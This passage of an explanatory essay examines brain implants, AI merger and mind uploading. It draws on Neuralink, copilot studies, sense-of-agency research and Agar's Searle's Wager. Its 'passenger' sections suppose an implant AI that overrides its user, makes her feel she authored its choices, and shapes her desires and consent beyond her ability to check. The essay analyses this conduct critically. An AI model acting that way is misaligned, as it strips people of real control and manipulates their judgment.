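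### Studies of people who rely on AI for thinking

People already hand a good deal of thinking to AI. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues used scalp electrodes to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. The ChatGPT group had the weakest links between activity in different brain regions. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written.

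In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 people who use AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a later quiz about the library, while those without one averaged 67 percent.

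These results make it more believable that people will give up abilities once a machine supplies them, which is part of Bostrom's second premise. They do not show anyone losing consciousness. The scalp recordings measured how activity in different regions varied together, which changes with the task, and reading a chatbot's paragraph is a different task from composing one. It is also unsurprising that people forget sentences they didn't write. The ChatGPT users may have had fewer experiences of searching for a word, but they saw the screen and felt the keys like everyone else in the study, and they lost no neurons.

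## The conscious human as a passenger in a merger with AI

The essay writers who used ChatGPT could close the program and write for themselves, but someone whose AI connects to her brain and acts for her might not have that option. She might become a passenger who keeps all her neurons and stays conscious while the AI makes the decisions.

Suppose Ruth has an AI implant connected to her muscles and to the parts of her brain that plan actions. She could become a passenger in three ways.

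- As a captive, she knows that the AI decides and she can't stop it, like Searle's patient who hears his own voice say things he doesn't mean.
- As a mistaken author, she feels that she is deciding, but the AI has already decided. It might start her hand moving toward the teapot and give her a feeling of wanting tea at the same moment.
- As a rubber stamp, she gives or refuses approval when the AI asks for it, but she can't check enough of its decisions to make a difference.

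A captive would complain if she had any way to communicate that the AI did not control, even one finger, but a mistaken author would not complain because nothing would seem wrong to her. A human who acts as a rubber stamp could describe her situation quite accurately and still not realise how little her approval changes.

### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case for merging with AI begins with how slowly people communicate. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, he estimates that a person's average output is below one bit per second, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many words or word fragments in a day. For an AI that communicates at terabits per second, he says, dealing with a person would be "like talking to a tree". Neuralink therefore aims in the long term to increase the data rate between people and AI, and he suggests that implants might reach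 a megabit per second in about five years. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* also argues that people will need to fuse with machines to keep their grasp on the world.

According to Vice's *Elon Musk Announces Plan to Merge Human Brains With AI*, Musk said a fast enough interface would let people "go along for the ride". The phrase is unfortunate because it also describes what a passenger does.

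A faster connection helps only if the brain has more to send. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people act, perceive and think at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

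Slow fingers don't seem to explain the rate of about 10 bits per second. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second while his hands had little to do. Estimates for other tasks range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, so 10 is only a rough figure. But these differences are tiny compared with the 1.6 billion or so bits per second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can send.

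Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is more cautious, because all the measurements behind this estimate come from people using their natural bodies, and a faster inner stream of plans might exist. But Jiang still doubts that more electrodes would speed up human expression by orders of magnitude. An implant may detect a word that someone is only considering, or an action that she is about to cancel. She still has to choose what she means and confirm it, and extra electrodes don't speed up those steps much.

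This is a problem for Musk's proposal, because engineers can make the combined system run faster than Ruth can confirm signals only by letting it act on signals she hasn't confirmed. Past a certain speed, a better connection would therefore make her less the author of what the system does.

### From bottleneck to passenger

The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy supports implants for disabled people but expects a merger with AI to go badly later. In Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman'*, he says that once he is no longer smarter or more creative than the AI, the system will find him to be a "biological bottleneck". The Conversation's *Merging our brains with machines won't stop the rise of the robots* likewise argues that people may be useful in such systems at first, but that the reasons to include them may dwindle as the machines improve.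 With an added premise about incentives, the argument is as follows.

1. The AI part of the combined system is faster and more capable than the biological part.
2. The system gets better results by following the AI's choices than by letting the person change them.
3. Whoever controls the set-up will choose the arrangement that gets better results.
4. So the biological part gradually stops shaping outcomes.

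The premise about speed is hard to dispute. Zheng and Meister note that programs competing against people at the video game StarCraft have to slow down to a human rate of action to make the contest fair. Competition makes the premise about incentives plausible too. According to the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), D. Scott Phoenix predicted at TED 2026 that workers would accept brain chips because their colleagues had them. Those workers would be under the same competitive pressure to stop overruling their chips.

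The premise about better results is more doubtful, because it depends on who decides what counts as better. If Ruth's AI trades shares, profit is a fair standard, and her interference may well reduce it. But if she is deciding whether to forgive her sister, an AI that overrules her does better by her standards only if it identifies what she wants more accurately than she does.

When Fridman asks what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, Musk similarly suggests that they might be a "source of will". He treats the limbic system as the primitive part of the brain behind basic urges. In his picture, it already sets goals for the much cleverer cortex, and AI could become a further layer that serves both. This would give people a lasting role, though perhaps a very limited one. Someone trying to quit smoking has an urge that she doesn't want satisfied. And if the AI's task were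 to satisfy her limbic system, it could stimulate that system directly without needing her to decide anything.

Strad, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a more hopeful view of the merger and suggests that an AI that was part of a person would have its motives tied to that person's. This might be true if engineers built the AI that way, but sharing a body is not enough, since a tapeworm lives in its host's body without sharing the host's interests.

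Even if every premise is true, the conclusion falls short of making Ruth a passenger in her own life. She could lose all influence over her employer's decisions and still choose her friends and her dinner. The AI would also have to control her body, or the choices that concern only her. If she contributed nothing, the system might simply drop her, which would leave her an ordinary person without a merger. (In Bostrom's scenario of competing uploads, the same pressure could remove conscious minds altogether.)

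Trying to protect consciousness could make the bottleneck worse. Gotchamobi's *Should You Merge With A.I.?*, a reposted opinion essay, points out that attention and working memory are probably part of the basis of consciousness and handle only about four chunks of information at a time. If replacing them with AI parts would end experience, a careful patient would keep the living tissue that supports them and enhance everything else. That tissue would then be the slowest part of the system, and the part a designer had most reason to bypass.

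### A thousand choices a second

Suppose Ruth's AI makes 1,000 choices a second and she can veto one every two seconds. In two seconds it makes 2,000 choices, so she can stop at most 0.05 percent of them. If 1 percent of the choices are bad by her standards, 20 of the 2,000 are bad. Even if she always vetoed a bad one, the other 19 would go ahead.

Specifying which of 2,000 choices to stop takes about 11 bits, or roughly a second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Working out which one should be stopped is much harder. If she needed only 10 bits of information about each choice, reviewing two seconds of the AI's work would take her 2,000 seconds, or 33 minutes. If she vetoed at random instead, she would stop one bad choice in 2,000. A warning system could direct her attention to suspicious choices, but she would then depend on a system that she could not check either.

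These figures look hopeless because they treat every choice as if it mattered separately. Suppose instead that the choices are small adjustments within larger plans, and that the AI proposes a new plan every ten minutes and waits for her approval. Each plan covers 600,000 choices. In ten minutes she can take in about 6,000 bits, the information in roughly 1,200 words of English, which is plenty for judging how to spend the next ten minutes. Her approval would give her real control, but only if the AI included whatever she would object to in its description of the plan and didn't start before she had finished reading.

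### What implants do in late 2026

No implant in use today makes decisions of this kind for its owner. Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain", but his implant only carries out the cursor movements he intends. *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (Dent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial in people with the paralysing disease ALS. A pivotal trial is a late stage of testing that can support an application to sell a device. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman) reports that more than 30 people have taken part in the company's work so far and that the implant is still experimental. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists active trials for controlling computers and robotic arms and for decoding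 words.

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that a man with ALS used his brain implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. The implant turns his attempts to speak into text and lets him move a cursor. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute.

The method that gives the typist 10 bits per second gives a little under 5 for this man's 56 words a minute. The connection is probably still the bottleneck for him, and Musk is right that a better one would help. His case is also reassuring about control. The words appeared slowly enough for him to read and judge them, and he rated 92 percent of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

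Implants can also control several movements at once. *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control* describes a paralysed man who steered a virtual drone around obstacle courses by attempting to move his fingers. In tests of finger control alone, he reached 76 targets a minute.

A few medical devices already act without the patient approving each action. Jiang mentions stimulators for epilepsy and Parkinson's disease that monitor brain activity and adjust their pulses in response. Few patients would want to approve each pulse, because they agree with the device's purpose and it does nothing else.

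### Sharing control with an AI copilot

*Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, shows how an AI can take over part of an action. The researchers tested three healthy people and a man with paralysed legs. All four wore caps of electrodes, which read brain activity much less clearly than an implant does. The healthy participants steered a cursor by using their hands and feet in various combinations, and the paralysed man steered it by attempting to move one leg or both, or by keeping still.

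The cursor task had eight targets around a central one. The copilot, a program that Lee and colleagues had trained in simulation, watched the cursor's movements, estimated how likely each target was to be the intended one, and pulled the cursor toward the likely ones. The healthy participants hit targets 2.3 times as fast with its help, and the paralysed man 4.3 times as fast. (The version published in 2025 gives 3.9 times for him, according to the abstract that Special Education Today reproduces.)

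Most of the improvement came at the end of each movement. The copilot made no statistically significant difference to how long people took to first touch the target, but the median time they then took to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds without the copilot to 0.05 seconds with it.

A second copilot used a camera to help the paralysed man control a robotic arm. It grasped a block when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put the block down when the arm came that close to a marked location. He moved four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes, a task he could not complete without AI, as UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports.

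None of the participants was a passenger, because each person indicated which of the eight targets to reach, which takes 3 bits, while the copilot helped with the steering. However, the experimenters had told everyone which target to aim for and which block to move. The study therefore measured how well AI helps people reach goals on its list, and it could not show what happens to someone with a different goal. For example, if the man had wanted to nudge a block off the table, the arm would have picked it up.

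Lee and colleagues warn that sharing control may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them. They expect future copilots to do much more, including guiding the arm's whole path. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes the same trade-off across the field, in designs ranging from devices that give the user sensor information to semi-autonomous machines.

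### Whether people can tell who is in control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing one's own actions the sense of agency. If this feeling were accurate, nobody could believe for long that they had caused an action they hadn't. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy volunteers to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping one hand. The computer sometimes delayed the cursor by up to 3.75 seconds, and in one of the two experiments it also reversed the direction on half the trials. After each trial, the volunteers answered yes or no when asked whether they had felt in control.

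Interference usually weakened the feeling of control. But when a volunteer was steering badly and the interference happened to correct the error, the feeling could be strong, and could even grow with the size of the correction. People apparently judged their control by whether the cursor went where they wanted. *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency* (Caspar, De Beir and colleagues, 2021) notes that acting through a brain-machine interface provides none of the bodily feedback that comes with moving a limb, which may be one reason people judged this way.

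Other experiments suggest the same. In *Mine Works Better*, people controlled a robot by imagining movements. When fake successes raised the apparent success rate from 80 to 90 percent, participants' average rating of their own agency rose from 3.1 to 4.6 out of 7. In *Embodied neurofeedback with an anthropomorphic robotic hand*, people felt less agency when the feedback went against their intention, but the difference between real and fake feedback was not statistically significant.

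There is much less evidence from people with implants. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* draws on experiments with one paralysed man, whose implant decodes the movements he intends and stimulates his arm muscles so that his own hand moves. Activity in his motor cortex varied with whether the feedback matched his intention and with his ratings of agency. His brain therefore detected mismatches, but a copilot that gives people the result they want produces none. His device also shows that a computer can already relay commands from a person's motor cortex to their hand.

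Given these findings, Ruth would probably take credit for an AI's help. They don't show that an AI could give her a goal and make it feel like her own, because the participants in the cursor experiments knew what they were trying to do. Deep brain stimulation, which sends pulses through electrodes implanted far below the brain's surface, provides closer evidence. In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues reported on interviews with 29 people who had received it for Parkinson's disease. Their movement improved greatly, but some no longer felt like themselves, and one said he felt like a machine.

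Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a more extreme case in 2004. A 62-year-old man's stimulator relieved his Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic. With it off, he was lucid but bedridden. Doctors asked him to choose while he was lucid, and he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulator on.

The stimulator had no goals, and the disease and its drugs can also change people's moods. But manic people generally think their grand plans are their own ideas. If steady pulses can change what someone wants without the change seeming to come from outside, an AI that chose its pulses to influence that person might change their desires much more precisely.

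### Processing that nobody directs

One reply to the worry is that conscious people have never directed most of what their brains do. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which processes huge amounts of sensory and motor signals in parallel, from an "inner" brain, which uses only the few bits needed to control behaviour. In Jiang's example, a skilled player turning a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second while muscles, reflexes and practised routines control the grip and the turning. If an implant made a thousand adjustments a second to keep Ruth from spilling her tea, it would be doing something she never did consciously. The number of choices she can't check is therefore poor evidence that she is a passenger.

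The reply works only while the AI carries out intentions that she forms herself. It also assumes that the AI responds when she changes her mind, as her own reflexes and habits usually do. If she decides to put the cup down, her hand follows, which it wouldn't do if she were a captive.

Someone could go further and argue that unconscious processes also settle people's goals, and that the feeling of deciding comes afterwards. Everyone would then already be wrong to think they consciously choose their goals, and an AI would only replace one hidden process with another. Even if this is true, the process in Ruth's brain is more her own, because it grew out of her memories, fears and affections, whereas a company could change the one in the implant overnight with a software update.

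### Delegation that the person endorses

Another reply is that handing over decisions can be an exercise of agency. Someone who hires a gardener and likes the result has not lost control of her garden. If Ruth chooses the AI's goals, understands roughly how it pursues them, learns how things turn out and can take the work back, she may get more of what she wants by deciding less. The people with epilepsy stimulators are in this position. On a generous reading of Musk's idea, anyone who acts as the source of will for a much cleverer machine is too.

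This reply doesn't help the mistaken author, who can't endorse an arrangement she doesn't know about. Whether it helps a rubber stamp depends on how much she handed over to the AI. If she asked it to book the cheapest train, she can check whether it did. But if she asked it to do whatever was best for her, she left it to decide what that means, and she may not be able to tell if it fails.

Ruth also has to be able to take the work back. *Mine Works Better* mentions a study in which exaggerated feedback helped people who were poor at controlling a device but made skilled people worse. That experiment was short, but after years of help with every decision, Ruth might find that she could still switch the AI off but could no longer manage without it.

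The hardest problem is an AI that can influence whether Ruth endorses what it does. If the implant can make her feel satisfied, her satisfaction is no longer evidence that she agrees with its actions. Doctors could follow the Dutch example and ask her with the device off, which would be a good test if the implant left her brain intact. But if the AI had replaced the tissue she needs to weigh decisions, she would be unable to answer with it off, and asking with it on would let it influence her answer.

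A captive may have agreed to her situation in advance. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore him when he begged to be released, and most readers think he was still in charge of the voyage. But he knew what he would hear and why he would beg, and the sailors untied him once the ship had passed the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, Ruth would never regain control if she signed away her veto for good, and her consent would cover decisions she could not have foreseen.

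## Searle's Wager against uploading and gradual conversion

A person offered an upload would have to decide while philosophers still disagreed about whether the result would be conscious. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and a 2011 article, Agar argues that this disagreement is a good reason to refuse. He calls the argument Searle's Wager because it requires only a reasonable chance that Searle was right, in his Chinese Room argument, that running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

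### The four outcomes

For simplicity, Agar assumes that uploading destroys the original brain. A person can refuse or upload, and the upload will be conscious or not.

| | If the upload would be conscious | If the upload would not be conscious |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | She lives, with enhancements that leave her brain intact, and misses larger ones | She lives, with the same enhancements, and has avoided death |
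| Upload | She lives longer, free of disease and with a far greater intellect | She is dead, and a machine without consciousness has taken her place |

Agar writes that uploading may be like an operation under general anaesthetic, after which experience resumes, if Kurzweil is right about machines, but that it ends experience as surely as a gunshot to the head if Searle is right. Only the person who uploads is gambling, because someone who refuses gets much the same life in either case.

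Agar doubts that philosophers will settle the matter in time. They have far better tools for examining the brain than Plato had, but they still take ancient Greek ideas about the mind seriously, while physicists treat ancient Greek physics as a curiosity. Perhaps a mind using all the computing power in the universe could solve the problem, but people have to choose before such a mind exists for them to use. Kurzweil himself accepts that objective measurement cannot fully resolve questions about consciousness.

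Agar describes the alternatives as fairly clearly binary, since a person either survives uploading or doesn't. But his table leaves out the possibility that the upload is conscious but is somebody else. For a person deciding out of self-interest, that outcome counts as death. Including it strengthens the wager, because she must believe that the upload would be her as well as that computers can be conscious. The table also treats every conscious upload as a success, though some ways of surviving would be much worse than dying. In a LessWrong discussion of Agar's article, a participant cited the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload millions of times and torture the copies.

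### Why the odds matter

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people who doubt God's existence should still try to believe. If God exists, believers gain an eternity in paradise, and if not, they lose only some time and effort. Since the possible reward is infinite, any chance of it outweighs a finite loss, so Pascal didn't need to show that God was likely to exist.

Agar doesn't endorse Pascal's argument, and he can't argue as Pascal does that even a tiny probability is decisive, because nothing in his table is infinite. If uploading had a one-in-a-billion chance of costing someone 1,000 years of life, the average loss would be about 32 seconds, and a modest benefit would outweigh it. Agar therefore has to show that the chance of failure is much larger than one in a billion.

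Agar expects that a poll of philosophers of mind would find some hostility to Searle's argument. But he thinks they should take its conclusion seriously, because intelligent people accept it after weighing the reasons, rather than out of ideology or for money. He contrasts them with tobacco companies defending the health benefits of cigarettes. A philosopher may vigorously defend the view that computers can think in a debate while being only 80 percent confident in it. He contends that a doubt of 20 percent, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational.

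### What the chooser could lose and gain

Agar's case depends partly on how much a person who chooses to upload could lose. He relies on the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's idea of longevity escape velocity, the point at which new treatments add more than a year to people's life expectancy for each year that passes. People who reach it could expect to live for about a thousand years. Agar thinks escape velocity will probably arrive before uploading becomes possible, since uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain and a way to convert everything relevant about it into computation. The typical candidate for uploading would then be a healthy person with centuries ahead of her.

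Agar also argues that the extra gains from uploading would be worth less to a person than their size suggests. He compares a lottery ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million to one with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $100 million. Both tickets pay $100,000 on average, but most people would prefer the first because they don't value the larger prize a hundred times as much. If someone values it only five times as much, the second ticket is worth a twentieth as much to them as the first.

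In the same way, enhancements that spare the brain might already give people long lives, good health and an easy command of foreign languages. Few of their desires would require an intellect millions of times greater. Agar suspects that such an intellect could even make things worse. Radical enhancement might stop parents from caring about their children, and most parents would find that prospect as chilling as being unable to protect them.

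The blog Philosophical Disquisitions objects that the lottery introduces risk aversion, whereas the wager is supposed to rest on a simple comparison of expected value. This would be a problem if value meant dollars or units of intelligence, but not if it means how good an outcome is for the person. A second fortune then adds less value than the first, and the comparison already reflects this without any special aversion to risk.

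### The wager as a formula

In Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we Upload Our Minds?* (2011), the wager becomes a comparison of expected payoffs, with the complaint that there are no figures to put into it. A convenient scale makes it easier to see which figures matter. Let refusing be worth 1 and death 0. Let V be the value of uploading if it works, and p the probability that it works, meaning that the upload is both conscious and the same person. The expected value of uploading is then

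p × V + (1 − p) × 0 = pV

and uploading is the better choice only if pV is greater than 1, or in other words if V is greater than 1/p.

The last two columns of the table convert this into years, assuming that every year of life is equally good and that the two options differ only in length.

| Chance that uploading works | V must exceed | Life needed to justify giving up 1,000 years | Life needed to justify giving up one year |
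|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2,000 years | 2 years |
| 80 percent (Agar's figure) | 1.25 | 1,250 years | 15 months |
| 95 percent | about 1.05 | about 1,053 years | just under 13 months |

With a 20 percent risk of death, which is Agar's own figure, a rational person should still upload if she expects life as an upload to be more than a quarter better than the life she would give up. Kurzweil promises far more than that. The risk of death alone therefore doesn't make uploading irrational, and Agar's conclusion depends heavily on his claim that the extra gains would mean little to the chooser. He may be right. It is hard to say what would make a life a quarter better than a thousand healthy years, and if losing one's present attachments made V less than 1, no probability of success would be high enough to justify uploading.

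*On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism* suggests why V can be hard to estimate. Radical enhancement would probably be a transformative experience, one that a person cannot imagine before having it. The article cites Bostrom's invitation to picture a being as far beyond humans in sophistication as humans are beyond beetles. People can still compare some things, such as the length of the two lives. But if nobody can tell whether V is 1.1 or 3, the formula cannot clearly guide the choice at Agar's figure, because uploading would be worth 0.88 in one case and 2.4 in the other.

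### A dying patient and a patient who can wait

Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for someone with a terminal illness. Suppose a successful upload would give anyone 2,000 good years. A healthy woman with 1,000 years ahead of her should upload only if the chance of success is above 50 percent. A patient with one year left should upload if the chance is above 0.05 percent. Even if the patient valued the later centuries much less than the early ones, she could accept very poor odds.

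The healthy woman has another reason to refuse now, which is that she could still upload later. The formula omits this option because it treats refusal as final. She could reconsider in fifty years, when people might know more, or upload only when her brain begins to fail. Her main risk in waiting would be a sudden accident that left no time for the procedure.

She might hope to avoid the gamble by making an upload and keeping her brain. Her life would then continue as before, but she would keep her limitations, since only the copy would gain the new powers. Agar thinks this would be unwise because the uploads would grow more powerful at an increasing rate while biological humans changed slowly or not at all. He sees little chance of a stable social agreement between the two groups, which would be a danger whether or not the uploads were conscious.

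### What experts think about digital minds

The best available figures for p come from Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*. In February and March 2025, they asked 67 experts in areas such as digital minds, AI, philosophy and forecasting how likely it was that computer systems could, in principle, have subjective experience. The median answer was 90 percent, the mean 86.4 percent, and the most common answer 100 percent. If the chance of surviving an upload were 90 percent, V would need to exceed only about 1.11.

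But the survey asked whether digital minds are possible in principle. Even if they are, the machine on offer might not be conscious, perhaps because it copied the brain too crudely or, as integrated information theory implies, because it had the wrong physical structure. And a conscious upload might be a new person. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 percent chance that this machine would be conscious if digital minds are possible, and a 70 percent chance that a conscious upload would be the original person. With a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 percent, and V has to be about 2.

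The experts also gave a median probability of 73 percent that anyone would ever create a digital mind. This lower figure is less useful for the wager because it includes the chance that catastrophes, regulation or decisions not to build such systems would prevent digital minds from being created. Someone offered an upload would already know that none of these had stopped the technology.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Using the survey to support Kurzweil's side also involves some double counting, because participants cited the argument from gradual replacement among the reasons for their confidence. A reader who has already weighed that argument and found it inconclusive shouldn't treat the experts' confidence as entirely separate evidence.

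The survey is evidence against giving Searle's view even odds. It is also somewhat encouraging for people considering an upload, because participants judged brain simulations to be the kind of computer system most likely to support experience in principle. A probability between 50 and 90 percent that a very detailed upload would be conscious seems defensible, though nobody has a good way to choose within that range.

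### Conversion in a hundred steps

Many people would find it easier to replace their brain gradually than to upload all at once. Agar's definition of uploading covers both gradual replacement and copying a mind, although a commentary published by IEET, the institute behind the journal that published his article, treats his argument as being only about copying. In a gradual conversion, he looks for the "decisive event", after which electronic circuits replace the biological brain as the main vehicle of the person's psychology. Any remaining neurons are then accessories to the circuits.

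He admits that the timing of this event may be vague and that it could be spread over several operations. This is a practical problem for someone who plans to stop just before it, because if no single operation is clearly decisive, she will never reach one that she clearly ought to refuse.

The decisive event may also be the wrong thing to watch for, because it is defined by which parts do most of the mind's processing, and consciousness might depend on something else. If Lamme's theory is correct and silicon can't support experience, Ruth could lose her visual experience long before most of her mind was electronic.

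The total risk depends on how the risks of the separate operations are related. Suppose that Ruth's conversion takes 100 operations and that each has a 1 percent chance of ending her consciousness. If the risks are independent, like the risk that a surgeon's hand will slip, her chance of remaining conscious through all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. To justify the risk, life as an upload would have to be worth more than 2.7 times what she has now.

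Suppose instead that all the risk comes from one unknown fact, whether chips of this kind can support experience. There is a 1 percent chance that they cannot, in which case the conversion will fail. Otherwise every operation is safe. Her chance of survival is then 99 percent no matter how many operations she has, and V needs to exceed only 1.01.

The philosophical risk is mostly of this shared kind, since the laws of nature don't change between operations. But on Agar's figures the shared risk would be much larger than 1 percent, and it probably wouldn't all fall on the first operation, because hardly anyone thinks a single small chip would end a person's consciousness. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the chips can't support experience, and that if they can't, Ruth's experience is equally likely to stop at any of the operations. Each operation then adds 0.2 percentage points to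 her risk. Her total risk is 2 percent after 10 operations, 10 percent after 50, and 20 percent after all 100.

By the end of these operations, her life has to be a quarter better, just as if she had uploaded all at once. Each operation looks easy to justify on its own because it has to improve her life by only about 0.2 percent, but the required improvements add up. Ordinary surgical risks would raise the total required improvement further. If each operation also had an independent 0.1 percent chance of killing her, her chance of surviving all 100 would fall from 80 to about 72 percent, and V would have to be almost 1.4.

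Going slowly gives her the chance to stop. The early operations might restore her sight or her memory at little risk, while the later ones might only make a healthy mind somewhat faster. Agar would stop well before the decisive event.

Going slowly would also help if she could learn from each step. If she somehow knew after 50 operations that she was still fully conscious, the chance that the chips can support experience would rise from 80 to about 89 percent. Her saying so would not justify this increase, because she would say it whether or not it was true.

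Gradual conversion may be more likely to preserve identity. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that it is rational to think that people can survive gradual replacement but not having their brain scanned and copied. If that is right, p is higher for the gradual method. In the illustration above, raising the chance of being the same person from 70 to 95 percent would raise p from about 50 to about 68 percent and lower the required V from about 2 to about 1.5. The risk that silicon can't support experience would stay the same, since Ruth would end up with an electronic brain either way.

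### Levy's objections

In *Searle's Wager* (2011), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the wager proves far too much. He says Agar relies on the principle that people should avoid actions that might entail death, which covers too many actions to guide anyone. Crossing a road might entail death. So might genetic enhancement, according to IEET's account of the paper, and so might the implants that Agar recommends as a safe alternative to uploading. Agar assumes that the brain is modular enough for engineers to improve one part and leave the person's consciousness intact, but this might be false.

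Levy criticizes a passage in Agar's book, which also appears in the article, that says the wager requires only a nonzero probability that Searle is correct. That is clearly wrong as a principle for finite risks. Under the formula, a gain of only about one part in a million is enough to justify a one-in-a-million risk of death, and crossing the road for a good lunch could easily provide that gain.

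However, the same article adds that a tiny probability might not be enough, so the quality of Searle's argument matters. IEET's commentary likewise never took Agar to mean that any risk at all would settle the question. The objection therefore applies only to a carelessly worded sentence, not to the rest of the argument. The point about implants is more damaging because it shows that Agar has to compare two risky options. If a memory implant had a 1 percent chance of ending consciousness and uploading had a 20 percent chance, the implant would be much safer, but it would also need a justification.

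Levy also argues that uploading is less likely to entail death than Agar recognises. One of his reasons, according to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Is mind-uploading existentially risky?* (2014), is that losing consciousness might not be the same as dying. On an organism view of identity, a person is a living animal and can survive the loss of her consciousness, and Levy thinks a modified version of this view could apply to uploads. It is hard to see how, since uploading leaves no living organism. Even if an unconscious upload counted as the same person, most people would see little value in surviving that way, so the bad outcome would still be worth about 0.

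Another objection is that Agar judges the losses and gains of uploading from different points in time. He describes the losses for a future person with a thousand years ahead of her, but relies on the desires of people today to describe the gains. Levy illustrates the difference with a choice between a certain £1 million and a 1 percent chance of £150 million. Most people would take the certain million, although the gamble pays £1.5 million on average. But a multimillionaire might prefer the gamble, because another million would not change her life. People who already have centuries of health and several enhancements might likewise care a great deal about what only uploading could add.

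Agar had considered a similar comparison, in which Donald Trump looks down on a million dollars. He answered that people today can't adopt the standpoint of the superintelligent, because they have to decide in advance. That is true of people today, but uploads will be offered to later people whose standpoint is somewhere between ours and that of the superintelligent, and nobody knows what they will want. Agar's estimate of V is therefore much less secure than his estimate of what they could lose.

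### Agar's reply

Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to Philosophical Disquisitions, he concedes that the probabilities matter and that the risk has to be more than merely possible. He then defends a principle of epistemic modesty, which holds that you should take seriously the possibility that people who disagree with you are right if they have equally good access to the facts and no apparent ulterior motive.

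This advice is sensible, but it doesn't yield a specific probability, and it applies to both sides. A follower of Searle who is 95 percent sure that computers can't think should take just as seriously the many intelligent people who believe they can. Modesty should move extreme estimates toward the middle, making uploading look riskier to Kurzweil and less hopeless to Searle.

Agar supports the principle with an imaginary bet. An all-knowing being offers you a small sum of money if your main philosophical beliefs are true and death if they are false. Agar is fairly sure that everything is physical, but he wouldn't bet his life on it. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that this only restates the wager in a more general form. The imaginary bet is also much worse than uploading. If the money would improve someone's life by one part in 10,000, she should accept only if she is more than 99.99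 percent sure. Refusing shows that she is less sure than that, but not that she should turn down an offer that might double the value of her life.

He adds that the belief in conscious computers depends partly on other disputed beliefs. If physicalism is false, for example, conscious computers become less likely. That is reasonable, though Philosophical Disquisitions warns that anything can look improbable if it depends on enough uncertain claims. Ten independent claims that are each 90 percent likely have only a 35 percent chance of all being true. Several theories that reject physicalism, including Chalmers's own, allow for conscious machines, so conscious computers may not be much less likely if physicalism is false.

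Agar questions the gains, replying that a mind of the kind Kurzweil hopes for might resemble a hive, with little individuality and values alien to ours. Levy had compared people who invest in uploading now to a man in his early fifties who learns bridge, which doesn't yet interest him, because he may enjoy it when he retires. Agar thinks the comparison fails because the man is planning for a recognisably human retirement. This is a fair answer to Kurzweil, but a weaker reason to refuse a modest upload that would leave a person thinking and feeling much as before, though such an upload would also offer fewer advantages over a healthy brain.

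The two also disagree about the implications for research. Agar wants researchers to proceed with caution now, partly because life extension will probably arrive before uploading. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this puzzling, because a person already facing the choice either has access to life extension or doesn't, whichever technology was likely to arrive first. The likely order matters to people deciding today which research to fund, but they aren't risking their lives, and a technology that would be a bad bet for healthy people might still be worth developing for those who are dying.

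### Whether the bold would outlast the cautious

Mandik (2015), in *Metaphysical Daring as a Posthuman Survival Strategy*, finds the arguments for and against surviving an upload equally strong. On one side, an upload looks like a copy, especially if the original brain still exists. On the other, William Gibson's *Neuromancer* is one novel even though thousands of copies exist, and a person might be more like the novel than like one of the printed books. Mandik suspects that argument will not settle the dispute.

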